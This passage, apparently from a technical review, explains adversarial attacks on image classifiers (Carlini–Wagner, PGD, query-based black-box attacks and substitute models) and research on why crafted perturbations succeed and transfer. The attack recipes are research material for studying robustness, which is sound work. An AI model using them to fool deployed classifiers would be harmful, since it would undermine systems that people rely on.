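In the two-input example, this perturbation is −(0.2/5) · (2, −1) = (−0.08, 0.04), which moves the input to (0.22, 0.44), where the score is exactly 0. Going very slightly further flips the label. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is 0.089, compared with 0.141 for the FGSM perturbation. For a deep network, the first step usually misses the real boundary, so DeepFool linearises again at the new point and repeats until the label changes.

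Carlini and Wagner instead kept the penalty method of 2013 and changed its parts. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

h(x') = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x') − Zₜ(x'), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the score of class i before the softmax. The difference inside h measures how far the target class trails the highest-scoring other class. With κ = 0, the penalty vanishes once the target has caught up, and from then on only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target is ahead by that margin, which produces errors with higher confidence.

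To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack writes the image as x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which here is a new set of variables, not the weights. This works because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. A binary search finds the smallest c that works, and the attack starts from several random points to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole levels from 0 to 255. If rounding spoils the result, a further search adjusts one pixel at a time. This repair never failed in the reported tests.

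Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used. With some penalties computed from the softmax output, the gradient was tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later, when the attack should have been shrinking the perturbation.

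An ℓ∞ version needed another change, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent would shrink that entry while another grew, then do the reverse, without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold, and lowered the threshold each time the attack brought all the entries below it. On ImageNet, the attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

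Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks for the same norms, though none took more than a few minutes per image. The attacks are still approximate, because gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum.

### How close do the attacks come to the worst case?

Mądry and colleagues investigated how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the norm ball around each one until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. But the runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. The ball therefore contains many separate local maxima with similar losses.

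Mądry and colleagues inferred that an attack that uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, and that a network able to resist PGD should resist other gradient attacks. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for these images and networks, PGD's result does not depend on a lucky choice of starting point. It does not show that PGD found the highest loss in the ball, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

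Even 100,000 random starts cover very little of a high-dimensional space. If PGD could reach a certain peak in the loss only from a region spanning half the permitted range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels, that region would fill 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about one part in 10²³⁶, and random starts would never land in it. Final losses can also cluster because the attack failed. If the gradient is zero everywhere, as it nearly was after defensive distillation, every run stays where it started and the final losses agree closely.

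Small networks can be checked directly, because a program can determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that a ReLU network is linear once it is known which units are on. They assigned a 0-or-1 variable to each unit that could be either on or off within the budget, and a solver then either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. This was feasible because small perturbations cannot switch most units. In one network with 4,804 units, only about 121 could switch for a typical image at ε = 0.1. The table gives their results for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist the budget in its row.

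| Budget ε | Errors on unaltered digits | Errors found with PGD | True worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD found nearly all of the errors at a budget of 0.1 but missed about a fifth of them at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to fail on an image when its nearest adversarial example was barely within the budget. The rows describe different networks, so the larger budget may not explain all of the increase in missed errors.

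In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues similarly checked the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with 72 hidden units. For the 38 of 90 ℓ∞ attacks where the exact search finished, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average gap was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Gradient descent found the true minimum when Carlini and colleagues first nudged the image towards it. Random nudges helped little, which is direct evidence that random restarts can repeatedly miss the best perturbation.

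Exact search cannot replace these attacks in general. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In 2017, the solver Carlini and colleagues used could handle networks of only a few hundred units. Tjeng and colleagues' faster solver handled a network with more than 100,000 units, though it ran out of time on a few images.

### Attacks without access to the gradient

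A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's input gradient but can train a substitute model. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records its predictions and uses them as training labels for the substitute. Since the attacker has the substitute's parameters, any of the methods above will work on it. The attacker then submits the resulting images to the target. The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, and it fails when the two models' decision boundaries differ too much near the image.

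The other approach is to estimate the gradient from repeated queries. If the model returns its confidences, the attacker can raise one input value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the results:

∂p/∂xᵢ ≈ [ p(x + h·eᵢ) − p(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here p is the confidence in the correct class, and x + h·eᵢ is the image with h added only to value i. In the two-input example with h = 0.01, the confidence in class +1 is 0.5548 after raising the first input and 0.5449 after lowering it, which gives a slope of about 0.50. The slope for the second input is about −0.25. To reduce the confidence, the attacker should lower the first input and raise the second, as FGSM did with the true gradient.

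That took four queries. An ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, so one full gradient would take 301,056 queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients. ZOO, the query attack that Yuan and colleagues describe, uses fewer queries per update by changing only a random selection of values. They report that its results were comparable to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but that the queries took a lot of computation. If the model returns only a label, small changes to the input usually leave the answer the same, and the estimated slope is zero. The attacker must first find the decision boundary, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters by changing a message one word at a time.

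## Why does a crafted perturbation succeed where random noise fails?

Random noise raises a classifier's score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects nearly cancel. A crafted perturbation changes each pixel so that they all move the score in the same direction. This makes little difference with two inputs, but with thousands the combined effect is enough to change the prediction.

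### Adding up small changes

Take a linear classifier with the score Σwᵢxᵢ + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σwᵢδᵢ. With FGSM, every term counts against the correct label. Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether each δᵢ is +ε or −ε. Each term then averages zero and has a variance of ε²wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up:

crafted change: ε‖w‖₁ = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

random change: mean 0, standard deviation ε‖w‖₂ = ε · √(Σwᵢ²)

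The ratio of the crafted perturbation's effect to that of random noise is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It equals √n when all n weights have the same size and drops to 1 when only one weight is nonzero. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the crafted change is 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. The typical random change is 8/255 × √3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller.

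If the image's score is 0.5, the crafted perturbation flips the label easily. To do the same, random noise would have to land almost 29 standard deviations from its mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of that is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹. It is like needing about 76% of 3,072 fair coin tosses to come up heads, when the share nearly always falls between 47% and 53%.

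The two-input classifier from the previous section had weights of 2 and −1, so its ratio is 3/√5, or about 1.34. One of the four possible sign patterns is the FGSM perturbation, so someone testing that classifier with random noise would find the weakness in a few tries.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the effect of a crafted perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If an image has n pixels and the average weight has size m, the perturbation can change the weighted sum by εmn without moving any pixel by more than ε. They suggested that adversarial examples are surprising partly because we live in three dimensions and aren't used to hundreds of small effects adding up to a large one.

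### Distance to the boundary

The same argument works for ℓ2 distance. Let D be the distance from an image to a flat decision boundary. The shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary. A random direction of length 1 has n coordinates whose squares sum to 1, so its component along any particular line, including that shortest route, is typically about 1/√n. A step in a random direction therefore brings the image closer to the boundary by only about 1/√n of the step's length, and the image has to move roughly D√n to reach it. The factor √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop. These are typical values, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary and require a much longer distance, and half of them lead away from it.

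Neural networks have curved boundaries, and noise could reach a boundary sooner if it bends towards the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much the boundary can bend before the √n rule fails. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side, each touching it at one point without crossing. Let R be the radius of the largest ball that fits at the boundary's most sharply curved point. Noise has to travel about D√n sideways before it reaches the boundary, and over that distance a surface of radius R can bend by about nD²/(2R). This bend is small compared with D only if R is much larger than nD.

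Their theorem therefore requires the radius R to be at least 5nD times a constant that allows for unlucky random directions. The distance along a random direction is then again D√n up to constant factors, with high probability. The requirement on R is strict, since for CIFAR-10 the radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. It also applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes, so it ignores the corners where several boundaries meet. The theorem assumes smooth boundaries, so it can only be a guide for ReLU networks, whose boundaries have flat pieces joined at creases that no ball fits into.

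Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The distance is then about D√(n/m). With 1% of the directions available, this attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one that works without the restriction, so almost entirely random noise can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it. In one demonstration, the attacker could only combine the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. An invisible mixture of these words made a network label a photograph "pineapple".

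This prediction held up well in tests. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images for each of four networks, one on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, and compared the size of the perturbations they found with D√(n/m). The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when m was only a hundredth of n. They drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries rather than measuring the curvature directly, which is hard in so many dimensions. The slices looked almost flat away from the corners, and a curvature estimated from them met the theorem's condition for m as small as a thousandth of n. Pure noise corresponds to m = 1, where the condition is much harder to meet, so the evidence is strongest for partly crafted perturbations.

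### Noise against crafted changes on MNIST

Researchers noticed the difference from the start. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run only from 0 to 1. People could barely read the results, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Their crafted perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel left none labelled correctly.

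It is fairer to compare random noise with crafted perturbations of similar size. Three small networks in the same paper misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of unaltered test digits. Random noise of 0.06 per pixel raised their error rates to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Perturbations of about the same size, crafted separately for each network, raised them to 100%.

Training on noisy images gave little protection against FGSM when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 with two kinds of noise on MNIST. One added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel, and the other drew each change uniformly from between −ε and ε. FGSM then caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. They argued that such noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so the noisy copies were usually no harder to classify than the originals. Some were easier, because the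 noise happened to push the score towards the correct label. The training images therefore included almost no changes in the directions that an attacker would use.

### Errors under noise reveal nearby boundaries

Random noise does sometimes cause errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rate of these errors predicts how close the decision boundary is.

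Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, if the boundary is flat. That component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The image crosses when the component exceeds D, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Turning this round gives

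D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1% error rate, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away. In n dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√n. This is 0.17 in three dimensions, less than the distance to the boundary, but 5.54 for CIFAR-10 and about 39 for an ImageNet crop. A classifier can therefore label 99% of noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, each displaced by about 39, and still have an error about 0.23 from the original.

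Lowering the error rate moves a flat boundary away very slowly:

| Error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. If a flat decision boundary were that far from an image, random noise with σ = 0.1 would cause an error about once in 10⁶⁷ trials, which is too rare to confirm directly by testing with random noise.

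The formula also explains why noise training failed in 2014. At ε = 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues used for their attacks on MNIST, random ±ε noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel. A network can classify 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly even if a flat decision boundary lies only 0.58 from the original image, while an FGSM step with the same ε has a length of 7.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The largest departure came from an adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were further away than its errors under noise implied. The distances are estimates, since PGD can miss the nearest error and the search stopped at a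 distance of 1.

They also drew a slice of the input space through a panda photograph. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different class, "indri" (a lemur), only 0.024 away. A prediction based on how often noise produces one wrong class can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another.

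The formula is also less reliable for strong noise. Crafted changes of 0.06 per pixel on MNIST have an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Noise with σ = 1 would push an image across a single flat boundary at that distance about 5% of the time, yet in the 2013 experiment it caused errors on 49% of the digits. Noise that strong can push the image across the boundary with any of nine other classes, and it probably moves the image well outside the region where the boundaries are nearly flat.

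Ford and colleagues' second result does not assume a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that if at least a share μ of noisy copies are errors (for μ below one half), then half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps errors farther away than a flat one does. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image could be farther from an error than they are. For example, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially on MNIST resisted small perturbations of clean digits better than an ordinary network but was no better at handling noise.

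On this account, adding noise is an easy way to check a proposed defence, because moving a nearly flat boundary further away should also reduce errors under noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The MNIST network shows that a model can fail this check and still be robust to small changes.

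### Half-spaces instead of pockets

Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling near an image would seldom find one of their rare "pockets" of adversarial examples, but their comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true of a neural network. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. A network's scores, however, change continuously with the input, so if the correct class has the highest score at some image, it also has the highest score everywhere within some small distance of that image.

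The experiments also suggest that the regions of error are large. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction. Once the label had changed, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, and the class scores changed almost linearly with ε. Any direction that agrees closely enough with the gradient will therefore work if the step is long enough, so an attacker does not need to hit a precise point.

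Ford and colleagues' slices also show an error found with random noise and one found with PGD belonging to a single connected region, which appeared to fill one side of a straight line. The PGD error differed only in being closer to the clean image. If the boundary is roughly flat, errors fill about half of the surrounding space, but random noise added to the image rarely reaches them because nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

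### How a model can look stable and remain attackable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned this picture into a series of theorems. The simplest concerns one image at a distance D from a boundary that is flat around it, and makes no assumption about where the image came from. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r, with r at least D, then

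P(the label changes) ≤ ½ · (1 − D²/r²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10, the bound is about one in 10 million when the noise length r is ten times the distance D to the boundary. When r reaches D√n, the bound rises to about 0.3 and no longer rules out frequent errors.

The next theorems add data. Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2D apart, and the classifier is the flat surface midway between them. The balls overlap heavily when D is small. Sutton and colleagues assume that neither class concentrates too much of its probability in a small part of its ball. More exactly, the density may nowhere exceed A times the density of a uniform distribution, for some constant A. They then prove that three probabilities approach 1 exponentially fast as n grows:

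- The classifier labels a random data point correctly.
- A perturbation only slightly longer than D would change its label.
- A random perturbation of fixed maximum length would not.

For uniform data (A = 1) with D = 0.05 and n = 150,528, the size of an ImageNet crop, errors on unaltered points are vanishingly rare. At least 99.97% of points have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.06, but a random perturbation from a ball of radius 2.5 causes an error less than once in 4 million tries. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as the axis. Almost every point is therefore about D from the boundary, which a crafted perturbation can easily cross but random noise almost never does. The loss gradient in this model also points exactly along the shortest path to the boundary, so the attack is easy to compute.

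A more general version drops the assumption about the data and allows a curved boundary, as long as the boundary is a flat surface with bumps and dips of limited slope. The bounds then depend on how far the boundary departs from flat and how the data are distributed around it. They still separate noise from crafted attacks when the slope is below 1. At steeper slopes, the bound on errors from noise relies only on points that no perturbation of the given size could push across the boundary, so it no longer distinguishes the two.

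The failure of random noise depends on the gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also study two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. Most points are so close to the boundary that noise flips a steady share of labels however large n becomes. If the noise is drawn from a ball as large as the data's, that share is about a quarter. So a small margin does more to hide the weakness from random testing than to remove it.

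Sutton and colleagues conclude that detecting a vulnerable image with noise can take exponentially many samples, which is true if the length of the noise stays fixed as n grows. Ford and colleagues instead fixed the noise per pixel, so its length grew with √n, and about a thousand noisy copies were enough to estimate a 1% error rate. A tester can learn a lot by increasing the noise until errors appear, but very little from noise as small as an adversarial perturbation.

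Their experiments only partly support the numbers in the theorems. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and in the median pair a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image and counted a success if any one of them fooled the network. Perturbations up to twice as long as the crafted one succeeded on 0.17% of these images, and perturbations up to five times as long succeeded on 2.6%. At ten times the length, they succeeded on 41%. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, perturbations of that length would succeed on at most about one image in 5,000.

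The most likely explanation is that the measured distance was too large. The attack searched for the smallest change along a single direction, and if it typically overshot the nearest boundary by a factor of 1.6, that would account for the 41%. Curvature of the boundary towards the image might also contribute. For two ImageNet networks, which have many more inputs, noise up to ten times as long as the crafted perturbation caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

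Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ up to 0.4 and got boundaries that were moderately further away, while Sutton and colleagues saw little benefit from training with noise on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Learning to handle heavy noise is difficult. One of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained at σ = 0.15, labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

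### Why is the boundary so close?

The factor of √n applies to both robust and fragile classifiers. If training moved every boundary ten times further from the data, crafted perturbations and random noise would both have to be about ten times larger to reach it, so the ratio between them would not change. In the CIFAR-10 example above, a crafted change of 0.96 flipped the label because the score was only 0.5. With the same weights and a score of 5, the attack would have failed. The geometry explains why random noise misses a nearby boundary, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the boundary so close to the data.

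For some data, even the best linear classifier is vulnerable to small crafted perturbations. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, consider two Gaussian classes with the same spread σ in every direction and centres 2M apart. The best classifier errs with probability Φ(−M/σ), or about 0.1% when M = 3σ. In n dimensions, the natural variation within each class has a length of about σ√n, which is 55σ for data the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A shift of 3σ towards the boundary is enough to bring a typical point to it, and this is small compared with the differences between members of the same class. To resist perturbations comparable in length to that variation, M would have to grow in proportion to √n, whereas accuracy requires M to be only a few multiples of σ.

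An attack on that ideal classifier moves the input towards the other class by changing the only feature that distinguishes the two. Shi and Ding also limited how far the attacker could move along the line between the two centres, to isolate the more troubling case in which the answer changes but that feature barely does. In their illustration, a picture of 19 by 19 cells belongs to one class if the central cell is light and to the other if it is dark, and the remaining 360 cells are noise. They trained a linear support vector machine on such pictures. An attacker could change its answer while barely altering the central cell, because the classifier also gave weight to the noise cells.

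An ideal classifier for these pictures would have a single non-zero weight. Its ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ would be 1, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget would gain nothing from changing the other 360 cells. For photographs, nobody can write down the ideal weights, so it is less clear whether the sensitive directions are useless ones that training failed to suppress or patterns that help predict the label. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of the networks, while other researchers have proved that for certain kinds of data every classifier must have errors close to the data. The √n argument is compatible with any of these explanations.

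## Do adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data?

An adversarial example made to fool one network often fools networks with different designs, and sometimes networks trained on none of the same images. Researchers therefore suspect that separately trained networks learn some of the same fragile patterns from the data.

### Transfer between separately trained models

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for one MNIST classifier also fool others. For each of six classifiers, they found perturbations just large enough to make it mislabel every training image, then gave the altered images to the other five. Perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units averaged 0.065 per pixel. The resulting images had error rates of 20.3% on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 38.2% on a linear classifier. Larger random noise,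 at 0.1 per pixel, caused error rates of only 0% and 5.0% on the same two models. Perturbations made for the smaller network transferred less well to the larger one, with an error rate of 6.6%.

They then split the training images into halves to test whether transfer depends on shared training data. The table gives the error rates of two networks on perturbations made for a third network, which had two layers of 100 units and was trained on the first half.

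| Change to the test images | Average size per pixel | Errors by a network with larger layers, same half | Errors by a network with the same layers, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted perturbation | 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Crafted perturbation, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation that fools a network moves the image only just across that network's decision boundary, so it fails on any network whose boundary is slightly further away. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations by about 60%, 43% of the perturbed test digits fooled a second network trained on a separate set of images.

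### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that helps, and an attacker can then alter the ones that small changes can disrupt. Networks trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network can also fool another.

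Their definitions cover two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With E for the average over the data, a feature is

useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

robust if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

where δ ranges over the perturbations that the threat model allows. A useful feature is correlated with the label, and a robust one stays correlated even if an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image. A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. The definitions build on an earlier model by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier can use one strong feature and many weak ones.

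For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In class +1, x₁ averages 0.5 and x₂ averages 0.05, and in class −1 the averages are −0.5 and −0.05. Within each class, the numbers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for x₁ and 0.02 for x₂. After scaling, x₁ has a correlation of 0.89 with the label and x₂ has 0.93. If an attacker can change each number by 0.1, the correlations fall to 0.72 and −0.93. So x₂ is a non-robust feature, even though it is the better predictor without an attack.

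The most accurate classifier for these data weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 8 for x₁ and 125 for x₂. It misclassifies 0.07% of inputs, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that uses only x₁. But an input at the class average is 0.08 from this classifier's decision boundary, compared with 0.5 if the classifier ignores x₂. A change of 0.1 is small by the attacker's norm but large compared with how much x₂ normally varies. Ilyas and colleagues study Gaussian classes like these and prove that, for a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

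### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a network the correct classes:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a target class t for each training image. In one version t is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
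3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network labels it t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel's color values by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person looking at the new training set would therefore see, for example, an ordinary cat labeled "deer".

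If the new network learned only what people can see, its test accuracy with random targets should be about 10%, the same as guessing, because the visible content doesn't predict the labels. With fixed targets, it should learn to call cats deer and get almost everything wrong. Its actual accuracy was much higher in both cases. The table also covers Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

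| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, the network never trained on a picture of a deer labelled "deer". It trained on faintly perturbed pictures of cats labelled "deer", and what it learned from them also helped it recognise deer in unaltered photographs.

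Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed version with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. They expected these perturbations to contain few useful non-robust features. The new network labelled only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the next class in the list, which was the label paired with similar visible content in training. They also tested the original experiment's networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, and measured 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

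The experiment also supports the paper's explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn shared features. Of five network designs trained on the images with fixed targets, those that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is only a correlation across five designs.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces comments on this work, which the online journal Distill published with the original team's replies. Two of the comments offered other explanations for the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the perturbations might contain faint robust features of the target class, and found that these could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets.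 Ilyas and colleagues accept that some leakage occurs but describe it as small. Leakage is a poor explanation for the result with fixed targets, where learning from the much stronger visible features would lead a classifier to the wrong answer.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images labelled only with another network's errors, and it still generalised to the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from errors. A network's errors contain information about what it has learned, so the new network may partly be copying the old one. But the copied knowledge can only help with unaltered photographs if those photographs contain the relevant patterns. Since the targets in the relabelling experiment were unrelated to the classes the images resembled, the new network must have got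 this knowledge from the perturbations.

Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a gap. Adding a faint, meaningless pattern to a robust feature produces a combination that meets the definition. It is useful because of the robust part and non-robust because an attacker can overwhelm it through the meaningless part. Ilyas and colleagues reply that perturbing images along such a combination would teach a new network nothing, so the relabelling result is evidence of something stronger than the definition requires. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the exchange with commenters had refined their understanding, partly by making some useful non-robust features visible.

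### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can edit these features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each image using an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be the activations in that network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores. For each image x, they took another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent to

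minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the rebuilt image, which they gave the label of x. Features left over from the starting image should not help to predict this label, because they chose the starting image without regard to it. They then trained a network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 | Accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
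|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The training method was the same in the first three rows, so the gain in robustness came from the data. The second row shows that rebuilding the images is not enough by itself. Other network designs gave similar results, so it is unlikely that the rebuilt images merely encode the parameters of the network used to make them. Rebuilding images cannot replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network to start with and gives much less robustness.

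Later tests of rebuilt datasets found the same kind of partial robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A similar network trained without the usual random flips and crops scored 8.2%. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that training on rebuilt images gave 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, it gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

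### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Another comment in the Distill exchange, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that some adversarial examples are simply faults of one particular network. To construct them, Nakkiran used an ensemble of other networks trained in the same way. The attack looks for an altered image x' that makes this sum small:

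L(attacked network, x', t) + L(ensemble, x', y)

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target t, and the second keeps the ensemble at the correct label y. If these examples contained useful features of class t, a new network should be able to learn from them, as in the relabelling experiment. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment with them on CIFAR-10, the new network's accuracy was close to guessing, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. With ordinary PGD examples, accuracy was 62.0% and 33.4%.

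Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never ruled out other causes. They argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they rely on non-robust features, even if there is no other cause. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because perturbations designed not to transfer contained nothing that a new network could use.

Nakkiran made these examples deliberately, so they are no guide to how often ordinary attacks find such faults. Crawford and colleagues call them "adversarial bugs" and devised a measure to detect them. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters and average the copies' outputs. They then calculate

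JSΔ = (distance between the average outputs for x and x') ÷ (typical distance for two unaltered images with the same pair of labels)

Distance here means the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical. A JSΔ of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would. A value near 0 means the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely affected the copies, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

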